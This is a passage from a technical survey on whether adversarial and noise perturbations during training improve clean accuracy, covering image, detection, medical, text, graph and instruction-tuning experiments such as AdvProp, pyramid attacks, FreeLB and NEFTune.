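| Gaussian noise | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| PGD attack | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| AugMix (blends of several alterations) | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| RandAugment | 95.8% | 96.3% |

Random noise did exactly as well as attacked images. Cutout alone gave 94.9%, so each added 0.3 points. Ordinary augmentation in the auxiliary layers worked better than either. The column for one set of layers also suggests why noise had looked useless before, since it gained far more from the second set than the attacks did. (The networks in that column did not all see the lightly altered images, so the second set does not account for the whole difference.)

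Merchant and colleagues also found that the main layers should not process unaltered images. They used RandAugment in the auxiliary layers and compared the results with a network that used RandAugment and a single set of layers. Accuracy was 1.6 points lower with unaltered images in the main layers and 0.5 points higher with Cutout there. If the purpose of the main layers were to match the statistics of the test images, unaltered training images should have worked best. Merchant and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the unaltered images.

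On ImageNet, the same arrangement with Cutout and RandAugment raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9% without any adversarial examples. Separating strong from weak augmentation can apparently produce a gain as large as any from AdvProp's third set of layers.

The comparison between noise and attacks has limits. The noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, was probably much larger than the attack's perturbations. WideResNet-28-2 is also a small network, and AdvProp's gains on ImageNet were largest for big networks. Merchant and colleagues did not try noise or attacks in the auxiliary layers on ImageNet, so attacked images may still have an advantage over noise in a network the size of B7.

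## Later image experiments: cheaper attacks, transformers and medical scans

Attacked images are expensive to make. In ordinary training, each image goes through the network once per epoch, forwards to compute the loss and backwards to compute the gradients. AdvProp with a five-step attack needs seven such passes: five to build the attack, one to train on the clean image and one to train on the attacked version. With $K$ attack steps and $N$ training images, an epoch costs

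$$N + KN + N = (K+2)N$$

passes instead of $N$. Mei and colleagues, who give this count, ignore a small saving, since an attack needs gradients only for the pixels and not for the weights. Measured training times agree with it. Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet. Ordinary training took 12.7 hours on eight GPUs, and mixed training with a five-step attack took 88.9 hours, seven times as long.

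A gain in clean accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless ordinary training gets the same amount of computation. Researchers can match the two by reducing the computation adversarial training needs or by running ordinary training for longer.

### Fast AdvProp

Mei and colleagues tried the first with Fast AdvProp, which costs no more than ordinary training. They cut the attack from five steps to one, which reduces the cost of an epoch from $7N$ to $3N$. They also stopped pairing every clean image with an attacked copy. Instead they attacked a share $p$ of the images and used the rest as clean ones, so that an epoch costs

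$$(1-p)N + p(K+1)N = (1+pK)N.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and one attack step, this is $1.2N$. Shortening training from 105 epochs to 87 brought the total back to that of ordinary training.

Fast AdvProp also trains on the image that the attack starts from, which is the original with random noise added. This requires no extra forward or backward pass, because the backward pass that computes the pixel gradients for the attack can also compute the weight gradients.

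At first this caused a form of label leaking. The network classified 88.0% of the attacked training images correctly but only 73.3% of the clean ones, even though the attacked images should have been harder to classify. Mei and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalisation. The same images shared a batch during the attack and during training, and the batch statistics leaked information from one to the other. Shuffling the attacked images between GPUs fixed this and raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%.

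They had to make two more corrections. They halved the weight of the noisy and attacked images, because each original now appeared in both forms, and rescaled the gradients so that both sets of batch normalisation layers learned as fast as the shared layers. Accuracy was 76.53% with both corrections and 76.20% without them, the same as with ordinary training.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Epochs | Total cost | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
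|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 105 | 1× | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 105 | 7× | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 105 | 3× | 77.5% | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, five-step attack, shortened | 15 | 1× | 66.8% | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, one-step attack, shortened | 35 | 1× | 73.9% | 59.6 |
| Fast AdvProp | 87 | 1× | 76.5% | 56.4 |

When limited to the same compute as ordinary training, AdvProp with a five-step attack ran for only 15 epochs and reached 66.8% accuracy, 9.4 points below ordinary training. Most of that drop probably comes from the short schedule, since an ordinary ResNet-50 would also do badly after 15 epochs. Still, the result shows that attacked images can't replace repeated passes over the clean data. Fast AdvProp gave similar evidence when half the images were attacked and training was shortened to 70 epochs to offset the extra compute, as accuracy fell to 75.4%.

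With equal training compute, Fast AdvProp raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 but not at all on ResNet-101. Mei and colleagues say that the method works better on larger networks, but these figures don't show that. It reduced corruption error more reliably, by 2.1 points on ResNet-50, 3.0 on ResNet-101 and 2.5 on ResNet-152. Combining it with Mixup or CutMix, two ways of blending training images, also reduced corruption error but left clean accuracy about the same.

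There is little evidence on the opposite comparison, in which the ordinary run is longer. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, state that more training time did not improve their ordinary transformer, but give no figures. A tougher comparison would use the extra time to train the ordinary model with stronger augmentation. Mei and colleagues trained for 180 epochs with Mixup and 210 with CutMix because such strong regularisers need longer training to help.

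### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both the labels and the boxes. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) adapted AdvProp to EfficientDet, a family of detectors built on EfficientNets, using COCO, a set of photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object. Starting from a classifier pretrained with AdvProp brought no lasting benefit, so they attacked the images while training the detector itself.

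An object detector has one loss for classifying objects and another for placing boxes around them. The gradients of the two losses often conflict and partly cancel, so attacking their sum works less well. Chen and colleagues' method, Det-AdvProp, instead attacks each loss separately, keeps whichever attacked image raises the total loss more, and trains on it through one auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers.

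| Detector | Ordinary mAP | Gain from AutoAugment | Gain from Det-AdvProp | Det-AdvProp's gain on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 34.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| D1 | 40.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| D2 | 43.5 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| D3 | 46.8 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| D4 | 49.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +2.7 |
| D5 | 51.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +2.3 |

The pattern resembles AdvProp's on ImageNet. Gains on clean images are modest, though somewhat larger for big networks, and gains on corrupted images are two to five times as large. The clean gains are slightly overstated because Chen and colleagues report whichever type of attack worked best for each detector. Attacks aimed at a random wrong label worked best for D0 to D2. Untargeted attacks, which are stronger, worked best for D3 to D5 but lowered the smaller detectors' scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

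They also tried three sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for each type of attack. The gain in accuracy on clean images disappeared, with D3 and D4 losing 0.1 points and D5 staying level. If the extra layers served only to keep different distributions apart, separating them further should have done no harm. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to excessive regularisation. This version also trained on two attacked images for every clean one, which reduced the influence of the clean images.

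Some of their other experiments give evidence about whether attacked images reduce overfitting. In one, they trained D3 to find one kind of object at a time. Adding attacked images raised the score for doughnuts, which had 1,585 training images, from 25.4 to 28.7. The score rose by 0.6 points for trucks, which had 6,377 images, and by 0.3 for people, which had 66,808. A regulariser should help more when there is less training data, as happened here, although the three kinds of object also differ in size and difficulty.

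Gains were also larger for detectors that started from random weights instead of a pretrained classifier, at 0.5 points for D0 and 1.3 to 2.1 for the others. Less overfitting could explain this, but the detectors may also have needed more training. Without pretraining, the ordinary detectors ended 0.9 to 5.3 points lower after the same 300 epochs. If they had not finished learning, adding an extra image to every update would have helped them catch up, whether or not that image was attacked.

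Later tests on other detectors were less favourable. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, applied Det-AdvProp to four lightweight detectors. On clean images, two gained 0.3 and 0.4 points, and two lost 0.1 and 0.2. On RetinaNet, an older detector, Det-AdvProp used extra computation and raised mAP from 35.6 to 36.1 on clean images and from 17.8 to 19.7 on corrupted ones. Mei and colleagues applied Fast AdvProp to RetinaNet with no extra computation. Its mAP stayed at 35.8 on clean images but rose from 17.6 to 19.0 on corrupted ones.

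### What replaces separate batch normalisation in a transformer

Vision transformers use layer normalisation, which normalises each image separately, so they don't need a second set of layers to keep the statistics of clean and adversarial images apart. Mao and colleagues still tried both methods on ViT-B/16, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.9% to 79.5% with AdvProp and to 79.0% with Fast AdvProp.

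One substitute is the adapters that Rebuffi and colleagues used, which are small groups of separate parameters. Herrmann and colleagues found another in dropout. Transformers usually train with dropout and with stochastic depth, which skips random layers. Adversarial training usually switches both off for attacked images, so each clean image updates only part of the network while each attacked image updates all of it. Since the whole network is used at test time, the attacked images influence the final model more than the clean ones do.

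Their remedy, "matched" dropout, randomly chooses which units and layers to drop for each image, and uses the same choice for processing the clean version, computing the attack and processing the attacked version. Ordinary training gave ViT-B/16 a clean accuracy of 79.92%. Adding images from an ordinary pixel attack raised this to 80.42% with matched dropout, but lowered it to 79.35% with no dropout for attacked images. With the stronger pyramid attack described below, the figures were 81.71% and 79.43%. But the networks trained without dropout for attacked images did better on sketches and repainted photographs.

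Matched dropout treats clean and attacked images alike, whereas AdvProp treats them differently. Perhaps both work because they limit the influence of attacked images on the network used at test time. Herrmann and colleagues compare matched dropout only with no dropout for attacked images, so dropout chosen independently for the clean and attacked versions of an image might have done as well.

### Pyramid attacks

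An attack that may change every pixel independently can destroy the object in the picture if its budget is large. A change in brightness can be much larger and leave the object recognisable. Herrmann and colleagues combined the two in a pyramid attack, which changes the image at several scales:

$$x^{adv} = \text{clip}\left(x + \sum_{s} m_s \cdot \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}(\delta_s)\right)$$

At scale $s$, all the pixels in an $s$ by $s$ square share one value of the perturbation $\delta_s$ in each colour channel. The inner clip limits that value to $\varepsilon$, the multiplier $m_s$ enlarges it, and the outer clip keeps the result within the normal pixel range. The scales were 32, 16 and 1, with multipliers of 20, 10 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 6/255$. The finest scale can therefore change a pixel by up to 6 steps out of 255, but the coarsest can shift a whole block by up to 120. Anyone could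 see a shift of that size, so these are adversarial examples only in a loose sense.

Their main experiment added different adversarial perturbations to the training images of a ViT-B/16 that already used RandAugment. The pixel attack had an L∞ budget of 4/255, and both attacks took five steps towards a random wrong label.

| Added to ordinary training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
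| Nothing | 79.92% | 67.49% | 52.46 |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72% | 67.17% | 52.83 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06% | 67.81% | 52.49 |
| Pixel attack | 80.42% | 68.78% | 47.68 |
| Pyramid attack | 81.71% | 70.82% | 44.99 |

Training with the pyramid attack raised accuracy by 1.8 points, more than twice AdvProp's largest gain on EfficientNets. The gain was even larger on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same gain, from 79.91% to 81.68%.

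The random-noise rows help show whether the perturbation has to be an attack. Merchant and colleagues had found that noise worked just as well as attacked images for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Here noise added almost nothing, even with the same pyramid structure, so on ImageNet the direction of the perturbation does seem to matter.

The gain shrank with more data. Herrmann and colleagues also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs. They attacked images only during pretraining. The pyramid attack raised accuracy from 84.42% to 85.35%, about half the earlier gain. A better network makes fewer errors to begin with, which could partly explain the smaller gain, but the attack also removed a smaller share of the errors, 6% instead of 9%.

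How much an attack helps also depends on the network and the other data augmentation used. On ViT-Ti/16, a very small transformer, the pixel attack raised accuracy from 63.58% to 64.66% with weak RandAugment but lowered it from 64.27% to 62.78% with a stronger setting. The pyramid attack helped in both cases. On MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolutions nor attention, the pixel attack lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while the pyramid attack, with everything else unchanged, raised it by 1.0.

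### One perturbation for every image

Chiang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for pyramid training by learning a single perturbation for the whole dataset. The perturbation starts at zero. For each batch, the network computes its loss on the clean images and on the same images with the perturbation added. The backward pass gives gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, which are used to update the weights to reduce the loss and the perturbation to raise it. This requires no separate attack, and training takes two passes per image instead of seven.

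They tested this on ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer, with two levels of ordinary augmentation. The weak level was cropping and flipping, and the strong level added RandAugment and Mixup.

| Training of ViT-S/16 | Time | Accuracy, weak augmentation | Accuracy, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7 hours | 72.90% | 79.85% |
| Pyramid attack, one step | 36.5 hours | 73.52% | 79.46% |
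| Pyramid attack, three steps | 61.8 hours | 74.68% | 80.19% |
| Pyramid attack, five steps | 88.9 hours | 74.18% | 80.10% |
| One pattern for all images | 26.6 hours | 74.57% | 80.28% |

RandAugment and Mixup raised accuracy by seven points without lengthening training. Training on attacked images added about 1.7 points on top of weak augmentation but at most 0.4 on top of strong augmentation, and it took two to seven times as long. For someone with a fixed budget who wants accuracy on clean images, ordinary augmentation is the first thing to try.

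Herrmann and colleagues' larger gain from the pyramid attack may partly reflect a weak baseline. Their ViT-B/16 reached 79.92% with ordinary training and 81.71% with the attack. Chiang and colleagues' smaller transformer reached 79.85% with ordinary training, and Rebuffi and colleagues, using a better recipe, got 82.64% from ordinary training of a ViT-B/16. A weak baseline can't explain all of the benefit, since Rebuffi and colleagues still gained about a point from attacked images with their stronger one.

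The 0.4-point gain also needs some caution, because Chiang and colleagues chose the budget on the same photographs they used to report accuracy. When they checked it on ImageNetV2, the chosen budget of 8/255 again gained 0.4 points, but four of the six budgets they tried gained only about 0.1.

In Chiang and colleagues' experiments, a single pattern without the pyramid structure lowered accuracy slightly at every budget they report, and leaving clean images out of the loss reduced accuracy to 78.08%. The shared pattern fooled the network far less often than attacks built for each image, yet clean accuracy was as good or better, so an attack need not be strong to improve clean accuracy. The stronger attacks helped more on corrupted images. Chiang and colleagues also examined a common explanation of good generalisation, that training has ended in a flat region where small changes to the weights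 barely affect the loss. Individual pyramid attacks led to sharper regions than ordinary training, and the shared pattern made no visible difference, so flatness does not explain the gain.

### Attacks on visual words

Training on adversarial text often makes language models more accurate, and Mao and colleagues suspected that this is because text consists of discrete symbols. To represent images with discrete symbols too, they used VQGAN, a network that encodes an image as a grid of entries from a fixed codebook, or "visual words", and then reconstructs the image from them. Their method reconstructs a training image, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss on the reconstruction, adds a small multiple of that gradient to the original image and passes the altered image through VQGAN again. The classifier then trains on this second reconstruction.

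This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 76.52% for a ResNet-50, from 79.91% to 81.46% for ViT-B/16, and from 86.90% to 87.02% for a much larger pretrained transformer. The published algorithm computes the loss only on rebuilt images, although leaving out clean images usually lowers clean accuracy a good deal.

Mao and colleagues explain this by the mismatch hypothesis. In a ResNet-50, the batch statistics of their attacked images were closer to those of clean images than those of pixel-attacked images were. But the transformer, which has no batch statistics, gained four times as much as the ResNet-50. When they set the size of the attack to zero, so that the classifier trained on images that were rebuilt but not attacked, clean accuracy was still high and only robustness was worse. A simpler explanation may be that the rebuilding acts as ordinary augmentation and accounts for much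 of the gain in clean accuracy, while the attack adds robustness.

Neither this method nor the pyramid attack solved the problem of heavy computation. Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this problem had kept such training out of standard pipelines.

### Medical scans

Medical datasets are often small, so attacked images should be useful there if they reduce overfitting. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tested this with ResNet-50 on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 images from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training that used either one or two sets of batch normalisation layers. The attack took ten steps with an L∞ budget of 0.005 on a 0–1 scale, or about 1.3 on a 0–255 scale.

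They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen scan with the disease higher than one without it. With one set of layers, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the MRI and CT images and lowered it less on the much larger set of X-rays. With two sets, they found no significant difference from ordinary training on any of the three, whereas Xie and colleagues had found a gain on ImageNet.

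Han and colleagues found no significant difference, but they could easily have missed a real one, because they required a p-value below 0.001 and their main X-ray test set had 202 scans. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network with two sets came close to the ordinary one but did slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partly collapsed lung tissue.

Han and colleagues also retrained on 1% and 10% of the X-rays, and found that the network with two sets of layers needed the full data to do well on most diseases. A regulariser should have the opposite pattern, helping most when data is scarce. The network did worse than the ordinary one on pneumonia, which appeared in only 2.4% of the X-rays. They suggest it might overtake ordinary training with still more data.

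*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022) reports a similar result for microscope slides of kidney cancer. The AUC was 0.960 with ordinary training, 0.954 with adversarial training and 0.946 with two sets of batch normalisation layers. Neither alternative had a higher AUC than ordinary training, though the last difference was not significant.

### What the radiologists rated

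Han and colleagues argue that adversarial training also makes networks easier to interpret. For each network they made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by the gradient of the loss at that point, showing where a small change would affect the loss most. Six radiologists rated the maps for 100 images of each kind from 0 (no connection with the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous connection).

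| Scans | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set of layers | Adversarial, two sets of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The difference between ordinary training and training with two sets of layers is large and appears in all three kinds of scan. Random noise did not produce the same effect. One radiologist's ratings averaged 1.14 for maps from networks trained with weak noise, 1.35 for strong noise and 2.14 for attacks. Even the best maps scored below 3, the score for a definite partial correlation with the disease.

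A reader study like this can show which maps specialists find more relevant, but not whether a map reveals how the network reached its answer, because readers judge only whether the highlighted places make medical sense. A network could react to the right part of the lung and still depend on something else in the image. The ordinary networks' maps also looked almost like noise, so readers could probably tell which maps were which without being told. The comparison covers only raw gradients. Other ways of making maps, such as Grad-CAM, work with any network and might have made the ordinary one look better.

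The scale has no score for a misleading map, since its lowest score means that a map is useless. *A Review of Deep Learning Applications in Lung Ultrasound Imaging of COVID-19* describes a study by Born and colleagues that allowed for this. Two experts rated heat maps for 50 ultrasound videos from −3, for a map that only distracts, to 3, for one that is very helpful. A convincing map of a wrong diagnosis could do more harm than a noisy one that a doctor ignores, but the experts saw only videos that the network had classified correctly.

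Han and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the maps make diagnosis more accurate or reliable. To find out, radiologists would have to diagnose comparable patients with and without the maps, including patients whose scans the network misclassifies.

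## Experiments on text, graphs and unlabelled data

### From words to vectors

An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as they can the brightness of a pixel. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position for that token and 0 everywhere else. Changing the 1 to 0.99 produces a vector that does not represent any token. Swapping in another token is a large change, and it may also change the correct label.

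The model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred learned numbers, and these can change by any amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, attacked the embeddings instead of the words. Let $s$ be all the embeddings of a text joined together and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. The perturbation is

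$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

which resembles FGSM but has an L2 budget instead of an L∞ one. Training adds the loss on the perturbed text to the loss on the clean text. A model could evade the attack by learning embeddings so large that a change of size $\varepsilon$ hardly matters, so they rescaled the embeddings to have mean 0 and variance 1.

Someone who can only submit text could not carry out this attack, because the altered vectors don't correspond to any words. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow therefore propose the method only as a regulariser, not as a defence.

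### Attacks that need no labels

The usual attack raises the loss for the true label, so it needs labelled data. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, uses the model's own prediction instead. Let $p(\cdot\,|\,x)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to each class for input $x$. The attack looks for the perturbation that changes them most:

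$$r_{vadv} = \underset{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; D\left[p(\cdot\,|\,x),\,p(\cdot\,|\,x+r)\right]$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. The training objective is the ordinary loss on the labelled examples plus $\alpha$ times the average of $D[p(\cdot\,|\,x),\,p(\cdot\,|\,x+r_{vadv})]$ over all examples, labelled or not. The added term pushes the decision boundary away from the data. If the inputs of each class form a cluster, a few labelled examples can then determine the label of the whole cluster.

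FGSM can't find this perturbation. At $r=0$ the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient there is zero. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, use the curvature instead. For small $r$,

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,r^\top H r,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. Multiplying a random direction $d$ by $H$ again and again turns it towards that eigenvector. There is no need to compute $H$ itself, since the gradient of $D$ at a tiny step $\xi d$ is approximately $\xi H d$. One multiplication was enough in their experiments, and two or four did not lower the error. Training cost at most three times as much as usual.

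They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), hiding most of the labels in some experiments. Their control, random perturbation training, uses the same objective but perturbs the inputs in a random direction. The last row of the table comes from the text experiments of Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, who classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and had 50,000 more unlabelled reviews.

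| Data | Labelled examples | Error, no perturbation | Error, random noise | Error, virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST | 100 | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 7.39% | 6.78% | 5.91% |

With a larger network, ordinary augmentation and an extra loss term that favours confident predictions, the errors fell to 3.86% on SVHN and 10.55% on CIFAR-10, better than any earlier semi-supervised result that the 2017 paper lists. The result on CIFAR-10 with all its labels is more surprising. Clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points in a network with ordinary batch normalisation, whereas pure adversarial training with PGD had lowered it by about eight points in Mądry and colleagues' experiments on the same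 dataset. The perturbations were also fairly large. At the size that worked best on CIFAR-10 with few labels, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues describe the attacked images as close to total corruption.

For the text experiments, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow tuned the dropout rate separately for every method, including the baseline, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Attacks based on the true labels lowered the IMDB error to 6.21% even without the unlabelled reviews. A change in the word embeddings may explain the improvement. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", since the two words occur in the same grammatical places, but after virtual adversarial training it was the 21st. If a small step from "good" lands near "bad", the model can't keep its prediction stable and still tell a good review from a bad one, so training has to move the words apart.

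On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short snippets from film reviews, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while adversarial training on the labelled snippets alone lowered it to 16.8%. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow suspect that the loss term for the unlabelled data outweighed the small amount of labelled text. The unlabelled text came from Amazon reviews, which may also have contributed to the higher error.

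### Fine-tuning language models

By 2019 the usual approach to a language task was to take a large pretrained transformer and fine-tune it on a few thousand labelled examples, which is a situation that invites overfitting. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, attacked the embeddings during fine-tuning. FreeLB starts from small random noise $\delta_0$ and takes $K$ gradient steps, keeping the perturbation within an L2 budget. As Fast AdvProp later did, it also takes a gradient for the weights from each backward pass. It averages these weight gradients and makes a single update, so it approximately minimises

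$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L(\theta, X+\delta_t, y),$$

where $X$ is the embedded text. There is no separate clean pass, although the first copy has only random noise added, and all the copies go through the same layers.

The table gives results for RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Results are medians of five runs on development sets. The baselines for QNLI and MNLI are published figures, and Zhu and colleagues reran the others.

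| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 7,000 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 8,500 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative) | 67,000 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 |

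The gain on CoLA was more than twice the variation between runs, while the gains on the other tasks were below one point. Results on hidden test sets were more mixed. The average GLUE score of BERT-base, a smaller model, rose from 78.3 to 79.4, but its scores on MRPC fell by about a point. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, FreeLB gained 1.25 points on the development set but only 0.1 on the test set.

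FreeLB uses the same dropout mask at every step of the attack, much like the matched dropout that Herrmann and colleagues later used for images. This raised its CoLA score from 69.3, with a new mask at each step, to 71.1.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, instead keep the clean loss and add a penalty close to that of virtual adversarial training:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{s}\left[p(\cdot\,|\,\tilde{x}_i),\,p(\cdot\,|\,x_i)\right]$$

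$D_s$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, $x_i$ is an embedded text and $\varepsilon$ is only 0.00001 per number. Clean and attacked texts have separate terms in the loss but pass through the same layers. SMART also penalizes changing the model's predictions too much from one update to the next. Together, the attack and this penalty raised BERT-base's score on RTE, another task about whether one sentence implies another, from 63.5 to 71.2. CoLA rose from 54.7 to 59.1, MNLI from 84.5 to 85.6 and SST-2 from 92.9 to 93.0. The baseline was a rerun that scored slightly higher than the published one. Since the attack and the penalty were added at once, these gains reflect SMART as a whole, not the attack alone.

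Baselines on small tasks may be too low. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for longer and with a corrected version of the optimiser. This raised the median CoLA score from 66.2 to 68.4 without any perturbation, a gain more than half as large as FreeLB's on that task.

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed VILLA for models that handle images and text together, in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*. VILLA adds the perturbations in the embedding space during both pretraining and fine-tuning. They report gains on every benchmark they tried, and say the computation the attacks require is the main obstacle to using them in large-scale pretraining.

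### Graphs

A graph neural network works on items joined by links, such as papers that cite one another. Each item, or node, has a list of features, which the network combines with the features of neighbouring nodes. *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced FLAG, which perturbs the features and leaves the links unchanged. Like FreeLB, FLAG averages the loss over the attack steps, but it uses the sign of the gradient and omits the projection, so only the step size and the number of steps (three) limit the perturbation. Where the features are categories, as for atoms in a molecule, FLAG converts them to embeddings before perturbing them. It also allows larger perturbations on nodes without labels.

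Kong and colleagues tested adversarial training on the Open Graph Benchmark, averaging ten runs. Accuracy rose most on a dataset of products, where a network called GAT went from 79.45% to 81.76%. On a dataset of proteins, two of the three networks got worse, one falling from 77.68 to 76.57 on a measure similar to accuracy. That dataset has no node features, so the networks used features built from each node's links. The two that got worse used averages of the link features, while the third used sums and improved slightly, so the way the features are built seems to matter.

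The baselines come from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Kong and colleagues kept the baselines' settings for FLAG but also tuned its step sizes, so FLAG received somewhat more tuning. FLAG also beat the baseline when training time was about equal, which many image methods fail to do. With fewer epochs, training GAT with FLAG took 91 minutes, against 88 for ordinary training, and accuracy was still 80.64%, 1.2 points above the baseline.

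FLAG was also tested with AdvProp's remedy, a second set of batch normalisation layers. On a graph of scientific papers, FLAG with one set raised the accuracy of two networks from 71.74% to 72.04% and from 71.49% to 72.19%. Adding the second set brought them to 72.11% and 72.21%, further gains well within the variation between runs. With one set, the layers processed only perturbed features during training, yet the networks were still more accurate on clean features than those trained without FLAG.

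### Does the direction matter?

In every row of the virtual adversarial training table that allows the comparison, random noise works better than no perturbation, and an attack works better still. The curvature formula suggests why. A random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions raises the divergence on average by $\varepsilon^2/2n$ times the sum of all the eigenvalues of $H$, while the attack raises it by $\varepsilon^2\lambda_1/2$. If the model is sensitive in only one direction, the attack has $n$ times the average effect of noise, and $n$ is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

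Larger noise can make up for this, so Miyato, Maeda and colleagues searched noise lengths up to 50 on MNIST, but attack lengths only up to 5. They also tried averaging nine random perturbations per update to steady the training signal. The noise still did worse, so the direction of the perturbation clearly matters for these classifiers.

Experiments on large pretrained language models suggest that random noise can work as well as adversarial perturbations. Aghajanyan and colleagues kept SMART's penalty but replaced the attack with random noise, which takes less computation because it needs no extra backward pass. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a training step takes the equivalent of four forward passes, compared with at least six for SMART or FreeLB and three for ordinary fine-tuning. Over ten runs on each of three tasks, both the best and the median scores were higher than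 SMART's. The comparison with FreeLB is less convincing because it sets the best of their own ten runs on CoLA, 71.2, against FreeLB's published median of 71.1.

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, went further and dropped the penalty as well. They fine-tuned language models to follow instructions and added uniform random noise to the embeddings, scaled by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$ for a text of $L$ tokens with embeddings of $d$ numbers. The total magnitude of the noise is then about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, however long the text is. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, adding the noise raised LLaMA-2-7B's win rate from 29.8% to 64.7% for one instruction dataset, and its average over four datasets from 57.7% to 72.8%.

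They compared noise and attack directly on LLaMA-1-7B, this time with ChatGPT as the judge:

| Fine-tuning | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.30% |
| FreeLB, after tuning its settings | 63.48% |
| NEFTune | 67.45% |

FreeLB's gain amounts to about ten of the 805 test prompts, compared with about 41 for NEFTune. Tom Goldstein co-authored FreeLB, FLAG and NEFTune, so FreeLB's smaller gain is not due to a rival group running the method badly.

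However, win rates don't measure clean accuracy, and the noise changed the style of the answers. In the case with the largest gain, the average answer grew from 375 characters to 1,062, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of length on LLaMA-1, where ordinary fine-tuning won 32% of comparisons and NEFTune won 62%. Asking the ordinary model for long and comprehensive answers raised its win rate to 48%, so length and detail probably explain a good part of the gain. NEFTune's scores stayed about the same on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, which are much closer to what the other studies measure.

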